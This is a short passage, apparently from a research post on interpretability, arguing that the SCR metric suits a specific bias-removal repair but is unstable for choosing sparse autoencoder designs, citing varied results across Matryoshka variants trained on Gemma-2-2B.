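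SCR doesn't have to track the true features to be useful for a specific repair. If the engineer wants to remove gender bias from her classifier, the best dictionary for her is the one that removes it, whatever its directions are. This justifies testing the repair on her own classifier, but not using SCR to choose between designs for general use, which is how researchers mostly use it. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, three times each with different random starting points, and at the standard setting a different variant scored highest on SCR each time.
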